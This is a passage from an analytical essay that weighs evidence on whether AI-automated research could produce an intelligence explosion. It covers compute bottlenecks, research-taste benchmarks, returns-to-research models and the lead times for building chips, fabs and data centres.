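The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. It divides a company's research compute by the compute used to train its models, because testing an idea for a larger model may require a larger test. Training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation became cheaper. Yet companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests they had no good substitute for it. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The formula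 doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

With a fixed stock of chips, an explosion depends on whether returns to research are high enough, provided labour and compute can easily replace each other. If they can't, Whitfill and Wu's model allows an explosion only when each improvement makes later ones so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

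The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure the effect of that number. They warn that this could make its result badly wrong. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and some of the wage figures come from job advertisements.

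Better evidence would probably have to come from the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes figures on how the company allocates its compute. Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories give teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. Using AI labour would make this cheaper, and it would be cheaper still to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. However, the formula predicts almost the same result from doubling the researchers for every plausible p. A test with a hundred times as much AI labour would be far more informative, because the formula then predicts anything from 2 to 10 times the pace, depending on p.

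### Do small tests predict large results?

The disagreement between Davidson and the sceptics depends mostly on whether researchers can reliably predict how a method will perform in a large model from tests on small ones. If they can, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could run a huge number of useful experiments, but it could run very few if some methods show their value only in large models.

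Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the largest past improvements depended on scale. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements had reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested reduced it by a factor of about 8, although multiplying their separate effects would suggest 22. Even with generous allowances for improvements they hadn't tested, the total reduction at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

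They then compared two types of neural network at several sizes. The older type, the LSTM, processes text one token after another. The transformer, invented in 2017, is the basis of today's language models. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If this trend continued up to the training runs of 2023, an LSTM would need about 350 times as much computation as an early transformer.

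A second improvement, Chinchilla scaling, named after a DeepMind model, was a better way to divide computation between enlarging the model and training it on more text. It also helped larger models more. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

The conclusion depends on a long extrapolation, because Gundlach and colleagues' transformers had at most 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023. Better settings for the LSTM could also have narrowed the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, looked for improvements of this kind in data on published models and found their effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning and everything invented after 2023.

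If they are right, a fixed stock of chips limits progress in two ways. The first is that some better methods would bring little benefit without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, better algorithms raise C until A reaches 10 and C reaches 100. After that, further discoveries don't raise C until the laboratory gets more chips.

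The second is that researchers who relied only on small tests could miss important discoveries. A method might barely help a small model, or even make it worse, and still be very valuable in a large one.

Scale-dependence also weakens Davidson's argument from the past decade. If much of the measured algorithmic progress came from growing training runs, progress could have stayed steady even as near-frontier experiments became scarcer. That steadiness would not show that a laboratory could sustain progress with a fixed number of chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements used in two leading models and found that the compute needed to develop the more compute-intensive ones doubled each year. At that rate, a fixed stock of chips could support only half as many of them each year as the year before, unless researchers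 found ways to test them with less compute.

But the past may be a poor guide to what researchers would do without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories expected far more computing power every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that worked at large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that worked on the chips they had, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

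Small experiments can also reveal that a method depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale by comparing tiny models of several sizes. They had the benefit of hindsight, but AI researchers could run the same kind of comparison on many new ideas. They would still need large experiments to test ideas where the trend changes at a size that nobody has tried.

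An intelligence explosion that starts with more chips might also go further. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if progress depends on scale, better algorithms may improve capabilities much more at a laboratory with a large compute budget than at one with a small budget. Other models assume that a software-only explosion can't happen. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute, so their forecasts aren't evidence that progress requires such investment.

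### Can AI choose better experiments?

A laboratory that can't run more experiments could try to run better ones. This takes what researchers call research taste, the ability to pick good problems, design informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured the last two of these skills.

Jaffe and Sherburn's test has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the best documents from a large collection to train a small language model. The model describes each experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one in every run, then writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill. Each attempt can use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours and must finish within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who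 worked with the same coding agent and budgets, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the human experts. If an expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score, the model could match it with about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied so much between tasks. Among leading models, this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human expert.

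In the production function, making experiments 2.3 times as efficient has the same effect as multiplying K by 2.3. If the result held for a whole laboratory, it would raise the ceiling from 5.7 to 13 for p = −0.4, and from 32 to 74 for p = −0.2. If efficiency then doubled every three months for a year, either ceiling would rise another 16-fold. This supports Davidson's claim that smarter researchers can loosen the bottleneck without more chips.

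However, the models' final results have improved much more slowly. Their scores after the full 40 hours have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration. Near the end of an attempt, extra hours often raise the score only slightly, so a model that is a little better can match the expert's result many hours sooner without getting much further. An intelligence explosion depends more on reaching new results than on reaching known ones quickly.

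The tasks are also easier to test than much of the research at a leading laboratory. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and every experiment fits on a single chip, so TasteVal can't show whether a model would choose well when one test takes thousands of chips and several weeks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

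None of the 540 submissions checked for originality contained a truly new component. Both the models and the human experts mostly adjusted or combined known methods. The best humans were better than the models at recognising when a small gain was random variation. They measured this variation at the start, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

More thinking can replace some experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while it waited for results, and its experiments became about 38% more efficient for 53% more money, though the gain is within the margin of error. Models are also getting better at predicting what an experiment will show, which can remove the need to run it. They have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible prediction, which is still imperfect because results vary randomly. At the current rate, they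 would close 90% of the gap by late 2030.

TasteVal gives models their research problem, so it doesn't test whether they can choose a good one. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write research proposals based on papers available in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models identified promising broad directions about as well as people did, but were much worse at proposing concrete approaches. This comparison is an imperfect measure of quality, since a good idea could be one that nobody else had.

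Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to see whether better research taste alone could make AI research speed up faster and faster. The probability of this rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the three-month doubling reflects a lasting trend, that it applies to experiments on thousands of chips, and that models are getting better at choosing problems as quickly as at designing experiments.

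## Do improvements get harder to find faster than AI researchers get better?

Each improvement to AI software makes AI researchers more productive, for instance by letting the same chips run more of them. But it also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. On a fixed stock of chips, progress speeds up only if the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty.

Forethought's Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this race with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two copies. The outcome depends on how many papers each later doubling takes.

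| Papers needed for each doubling | Time for each doubling | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months | Slows down |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 months | Stays exponential |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months | Speeds up |

Research gets harder in all three cases. The number of AI researchers doubles each time efficiency doubles, so progress speeds up only when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. In the last row, the doubling times add up to eight months, so efficiency would in theory become infinite by then if rounds had no minimum length.

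### Jones's model of research

The economist Charles Jones published a widely used model of innovation in 1995. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. λ and β are the two penalties from Ord's version of the growth equation:

- **Duplicated effort (λ).** If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast.
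- **Used-up ideas (β).** If β is 0.5, the growth rate of A falls by about 30% every time A doubles, unless the number of researchers grows.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, roughly the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, L grows in proportion to A, and progress accelerates when the returns are above 1.

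Economists can estimate this ratio without knowing λ or β. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty. The returns to research then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if research effort doubles once a year while efficiency doubles 1.4 times, the returns are 1.4.

The returns determine whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on both the returns and λ. Suppose the returns are 3 and the first doubling takes a month. If researchers never duplicate work (λ = 1), each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinity in less than three months. If λ is 0.3, each doubling takes 87% as long, and the model takes almost eight months to reach infinity.

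### What other industries show

Ideas have become harder to find in many industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists, which found that steady progress required ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

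Such findings show only that β is above zero. An intelligence explosion is still possible as long as β is smaller than λ. For computer chips, for example, Davidson estimated that the price of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of total research spending, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI, though he thought both figures might be too high. By these estimates, the returns to chip research stayed far above 1 even as the research became much harder. Chip progress didn't explode, because a better chip could not do the work of a chip researcher.

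### Estimates for AI software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated the returns to research for several kinds of software in 2024. They compared gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort. Forethought reports these central estimates:

| Field | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
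| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data it needs | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so it doesn't show whether returns are above 1. The number of researchers in a field is also a crude measure of research effort, because their average quality may have changed.

An explosion would differ from the past in several ways, so Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, adjusts the 1.4 in five steps.

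| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Better training makes each AI researcher smarter | 2.8 |
| Further training and better scaffolds add gains of their own | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer look for easy improvements on ever larger systems | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around the final figure, which gives about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate at first.

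The final estimate depends heavily on the first adjustment, which assumes that using a doubling of training efficiency to train a smarter model is worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. If the figure is 1.7 and the other steps are unchanged, the estimate falls to almost exactly 1. Without any allowance for smarter researchers, it falls to 0.6. So whether software alone can produce an explosion may depend on how much more a smarter researcher achieves than an extra copy of the old one.

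### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) include today's mixture of human and AI researchers. Their condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without more chips or people if the product of three elasticities is above 1:

returns to research × research response × capability response > 1

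The research response measures how much more research gets done when AI becomes more capable. The capability response measures how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient. If their product is above 1, each gain in efficiency leads to enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further gains.

For the returns to research, Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power had all been roughly tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to a capability response of 6.5. The research response must then be at least:

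1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at that rate roughly doubles research productivity, just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which was too little for the loop to sustain acceleration by itself. That would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

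The 9% is little more than a guess. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's own work, which is only one part of research. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest point may have been worth more than the first.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The table shows how the threshold changes with that rate, assuming research inputs still triple each year.

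| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Required productivity gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (main training run, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (main training run, leading models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (Cunningham and colleagues' choice) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (the whole process) | 2.1 | 7% |

The threshold falls below 9% with the highest estimate, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research inputs may be growing much faster than threefold now that laboratories run so many AI agents, which would raise the threshold again. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI agents.

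The capability response of 6.5 comes from better data, but it depends on the assumption that more efficient algorithms help as much as more chips do. If the best algorithms work only with more chips, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the true response on a fixed stock of chips could be lower.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the research response from spending. A 2023 study of the trade-off between training and running AI models implies that one extra point of capability is equivalent to running about 15–30% more copies. If a laboratory spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point adds only 3–6% to its total research effort. For one point to add 15%, the laboratory would have to spend at least half of that budget on running them. Sustained acceleration is therefore much more plausible once AI does most research than while it is still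 assisting people.

Progress can be fast, and can even accelerate, without meeting the threshold. The threshold assumes a fixed number of chips and people, while real companies keep adding both.

### Simulating what happens after full automation

Forethought's simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, while the number of chips stays fixed. The simulation then draws four numbers at random from wide ranges.

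| Parameter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of the pace from twice as many researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is far below 900 because researchers duplicate work and must share the same chips for experiments. With Forethought's middle values, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress more, by a factor of 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together these give a speed-up of about 15. In a survey that Forethought cites, five AI researchers' answers implied a speed-up of about 10 when they were asked for a total, and 28 when they were asked about each source of gains separately. Davidson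 and Houlden chose a lower middle value of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

Forethought assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiment compute, so there is no limit to how much extra labour can speed up progress. If the speed-up were capped at 5.7, as in the previous section's p = −0.4 case, the initial speed-up could not reach even the middle value.

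The simulation also lowers the returns to research as software improves, until they reach zero at the limit. It measures the result in years of AI progress at the recent overall rate. Half of that progress comes from software, so three years of progress in one year means six years of software progress, or roughly a thousandfold increase in effective compute.

The last column of the table shows what the same range of initial speed-ups would give if the pace of progress stayed constant after the initial jump.

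| Amount of progress | Probability in the simulation | Probability at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

The probabilities for a whole year are almost the same whatever the returns to research, so they depend mainly on the size of the initial jump. Returns matter much more for short bursts. In the middle case, each doubling at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before, and progress starts to slow after about a sixth of the distance to the limit. With returns of 3 or more, the pace can rise steeply before the limit has much effect.

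Davidson and Houlden warn against trusting the exact figures. They conclude that progress averaging more than three times the recent pace over a year is likely, more than ten times is possible, and 30 times would require a fundamentally new kind of AI. Their result roughly holds when they include retraining time or assume automation arrives gradually. It excludes further growth in computing power, which would speed up progress.

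### Other models, similar odds

GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli, treats AI research as a collection of tasks. More capable AI can take over more of these tasks, while more efficient AI does more work on the tasks it already does. An explosion needs both, because the remaining human tasks would be a bottleneck if only efficiency improved, and the same chips would be spread over more and more tasks if only capability did.

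Tadepalli estimates that capability has probably been improving fast enough for an explosion, but that efficiency is close to the borderline. An explosion happens in 49% of his simulations. Uncertainty about the growth of efficiency accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined. The growth of efficiency also moves Cunningham and colleagues' threshold from 42% to 7%, so better measurements of it from the laboratories could narrow the disagreement considerably.

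Jaffe and Sherburn used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In this model, AI researchers grow in number and get better at choosing experiments. The group has tended to forecast faster progress than Forethought, whose simulation gives only about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

Forethought's figure is 60%, Tadepalli's is 49%, and the AI Futures Project's model gave 51% before Jaffe and Sherburn's update. These are answers to slightly different questions, but all are close to even odds, so modest changes to uncertain inputs can change a model's prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

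### Naam's case for a weak loop

The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop would have to be less than twice as strong.

A lower estimate of how much AI helps researchers can produce a gap as large as Naam's. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that range replaces the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic, each point of capability adds only 2–4% to productivity, and the loop would have to be about four to seven times stronger. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so Naam's range reasonably describes the recent past.

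Naam's argument also applies to the future. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith summarises it in four points: AI can automate only short pieces of research, each gain in capability speeds up research less than the one before, faster progress takes exponentially more chips and money, and progress has not yet accelerated. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that each unit of progress has been getting more expensive, but find that progress has accelerated.

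Rising costs are good evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, but ideas also got harder to find in chip research, which still had very high returns. The claim that progress has not accelerated also looks weaker than it did in September, because in November METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic and guessed that AI was responsible for most of it.

A more basic problem is that the strength of the loop can change. Cunningham and colleagues point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. A loop that is five times too weak while AI assists people could become strong enough once AI can do whole projects alone. Naam accepts that new data could change his conclusion and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

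Dwarkesh Patel expects such a change soon. Smith reports that Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where AI went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. Patel argues that in both fields AI can practise on problems with checkable answers and persistently combine ideas from many areas. The comparison is strongest for work such as making code run faster, and weaker for ideas that can only be tested with a large, expensive training run.

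### Would a million AI researchers repeat each other's work?

Most models assume that λ stays constant, so that going from one million to two million researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage as going from ten to twenty. Naam (2026) doubts this in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*. He finds that groups of AI agents are useful for solving many problems quickly, but that adding agents soon stops helping with harder ones. If so, λ would fall as the number of AI researchers grew, and an explosion could weaken even if today's returns were above 1.

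Copies of the same model are especially likely to duplicate work because they have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also argues that AI teams could eventually do better than human ones, because copies can share code and experiment records without years of education, and developers could train them to think in more varied ways than people do.

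Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to work on it. The point at which extra agents stopped helping would show how quickly duplicated effort grows. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far developers can move that point.

### Losses in every round

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is becoming central to AI research but expects each round of self-improvement to lose much of the potential gain. He says an intelligence explosion requires a loop that runs without people, brings larger improvements each time and doesn't lose efficiency. He expects friction to prevent all three, so he thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

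Lambert's main example is that AI agents are good at improving a single score, while the best human researchers make many improvements work together. A model can predict text better without becoming more useful to people, and fine-tuning it for one skill can damage others. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, so agents that handle only the easier part would leave most of the work undone.

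Lambert also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence included a fall in patents per person since the period from 1850 to 1900. That is weak evidence about the speed of progress, because patents differ enormously in value.

Progress can still accelerate when friction makes research less efficient. If the three elasticities would multiply to 2 without friction, and friction removes 30% of the effect, the product is 1.4 and progress still accelerates. If they would multiply to 1.2, the same loss leaves 0.84, and progress slows. Lambert's forecast of linear progress also depends on how progress is measured. A steady gain of 15 points a year on the Epoch index looks linear, but it corresponds to a tenfold increase in effective compute each year.

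Progress could also become uneven as improvements get harder to find. In *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026), Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. Each new model quickly finds the improvements within its reach, then gets stuck until a stronger model or better scaffold arrives. Until then, it makes sense for a laboratory to shift spending back to human researchers. A burst of discoveries after a new release is therefore weak evidence of an intelligence explosion. Better evidence would be a series of models in which each found enough new improvements to make the next one arrive sooner.

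## How long does it take to make better chips and build more of them?

With more computing power, a laboratory could run more experiments and shorten its training runs. But turning a finished chip design into a working chip takes about four to six months, and a new chip factory takes three to five years to reach full production. The world's stock of AI computing power still doubles every seven to nine months because companies started building years ago.

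### From design to finished chip

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. Designers decide what a chip should do, describe its circuits in code and work out where billions of transistors and wires should go. According to a TSMC statement on the industry site SemiWiki, customers now start working with the company at least two to three years in advance. This gives a rough idea of how long design takes, though the period also includes planning how much factory capacity each customer will need.

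Engineers then turn the final design into masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines use to print each layer of the chip. If the manufacturing process is also new, the wait for volume production can be long. According to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), customers were already submitting final designs in July 2026 for its next major process, A14, which is scheduled to enter volume production in 2028.

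The factory makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer, in up to 1,400 steps. This takes about 12 weeks on average and sometimes 20, according to EMSNow, a news site for electronics manufacturers. Another company or another part of the factory then cuts up the wafer, joins each AI processor to its memory chips and tests the result. Final assembly and testing take four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association for electronic components.

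Wafers spend most of their time in the factory waiting for machines, as EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site, explains. In a simple model of a queue, the time a job takes is:

total time = processing time / (1 − share of time the machine is busy)

If a machine is busy 90% of the time, each job takes ten times as long as the processing itself. At 50%, it takes twice as long. A factory could therefore finish each wafer up to five times sooner by leaving its machines idle half the time, but it would make 44% fewer chips. Better scheduling might achieve some of the same gain while losing less output. Even without waiting, 1,400 steps of half an hour each would take 29 days.

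### Data centres and power

The chips also need a building with power and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, but GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. After the roof is finished, Epoch AI allows about 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network.

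Money and urgency can considerably shorten the time it takes to build a data centre. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in 122 days after hearing that it would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The company saved time by using an empty factory building.

Supplying a data centre with power can take longer than constructing the building. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, although the largest American plants have historically taken two to six. Many data centres start with gas turbines on site and connect to the grid later. But Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* points out that the suppliers of turbines, transformers and wire would need new factories, which at normal profit margins are worth building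 only if AI demand lasts 10 to 30 years.

### Chip factories

In *No Permits, No Fabs*, VerWey (2021) examined about 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020. Production began an average of 682 days after construction started, not counting the time for permits and other preparation. Japan was the fastest region, at 584 days, and Southeast Asia the slowest, at 781. In the United States the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

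Exyte, which builds chip factories, says in *Challenges and opportunities in semiconductor fab planning and construction* that a factory in Taiwan takes 19 months from permits and design to handover. It puts the American figure at 38 months. Tom's Hardware, in *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, attributes the gap to slow permits and to American crews not building around the clock. This suggests that construction could be faster in many places without any new technology.

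After a chip factory is built, engineers still have to install the machines and get them working together. TSMC had completed construction of its second Arizona factory by April 2026 but planned to start volume production there only in the second half of 2027. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production.

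Adding machines to an existing factory is quicker than building a new one. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months waiting for equipment, mostly from ASML. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, one of which fills 40 freight containers.

### Thirty years of extreme ultraviolet lithography

Developing a new generation of lithography takes far longer than building a factory. Lithography machines use light to print patterns on a wafer, and shorter wavelengths can print finer details. Extreme ultraviolet lithography uses a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, down from 193 nanometres in the previous generation.

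Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese telecoms company NTT, presented the first images made with extreme ultraviolet lithography in 1986. Intel and other companies formed a research consortium with American national laboratories in 1997. ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006, and TSMC and Samsung began using the technology in volume production around 2019, about 33 years after Kinoshita's presentation.

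The engineering was much harder than the idea. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Early light sources were so weak that the machines printed wafers far too slowly to be profitable.

Better researchers could have saved many of those 33 years. Funding was uneven, and chipmakers had less reason to hurry while they could still improve the older machines. But 13 years passed between the first prototypes and volume production, and much of that time went into building complicated equipment, running it, finding out what failed and rebuilding it.

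### What AI could speed up

AI can speed up the thinking in each stage, but it can't speed up chemical reactions, deliveries or the curing of concrete. The table separates the thinking from these physical processes.

| Stage | Typical time | Thinking that AI could speed up | Physical work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a chip | Up to 2–3 years | Nearly all of it | Testing samples |
| Processing wafers | 3–5 months | Scheduling | Up to 1,400 steps |
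| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | Diagnosing faults | Assembly and tests |
| Building a data centre | 1–4 years | Planning and permit applications | Construction and installation |
| Building a power plant | 2–3 years | Planning and permit applications | Making turbines, construction |
| Building a chip factory and reaching full production | 3–5 years | Planning, finding causes of defects | Construction, making machines, trial production |
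| Developing new lithography | Decades | Design and simulation | Building and testing prototypes |

Some of the thinking has to wait for physical results. When a new factory produces too many faulty chips, for example, engineers look for the cause, change the process and make more wafers. If they had to wait 12 weeks for finished wafers each time, they could try only about four changes in a row a year. They can save time by inspecting unfinished wafers, and an AI with a good simulation might need fewer attempts.

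AI has already helped with chip design. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a system later named AlphaChip could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google has used it for several generations of its AI chips, though outside researchers dispute how much better it is than ordinary design software. In 2025 Google's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to improve computer code, found a way to simplify a circuit for multiplying matrices, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming chip. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the same year that AI had shrunk parts of the company's first chip. He thought human designers would have found the same improvements about a month later.

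Savings of this kind shorten a design project by weeks or months but don't shorten the time in the factory. Better designs may also become harder to find. One main source of past gains was less precise arithmetic, since halving the bits per number roughly doubles a chip's speed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* notes that common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little room to go further.

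The chip technology loop has a delay of many months, but its length depends on the kind of improvement. Forethought points out that factories can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, while an improvement to ASML's machines helps only after ASML has built the improved machines and chipmakers have installed them. AI would therefore probably speed up chip design well before it had much effect on lithography.

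### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Its newer figures are somewhat lower. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that this total tripled in 2025, and *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that it had grown 2.6-fold in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months.

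Sales growth has seen a similar slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate. Growth may still be slowing, but the latest figures could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

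About half of the growth in computing capacity comes from better chips and half from larger numbers of them. The performance of a typical AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, so the number sold must also rise about 1.6-fold for capacity to grow 2.5-fold. Energy efficiency improves by only about 40% a year, so power use nearly doubles if computing capacity grows 2.6-fold.

The stock of chips can double in less than nine months, even though each factory takes years to build, because companies build many factories at overlapping times. TSMC alone is building 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan. It has also been converting machines that made its older 5-nanometre chips so that they can make 3-nanometre ones.

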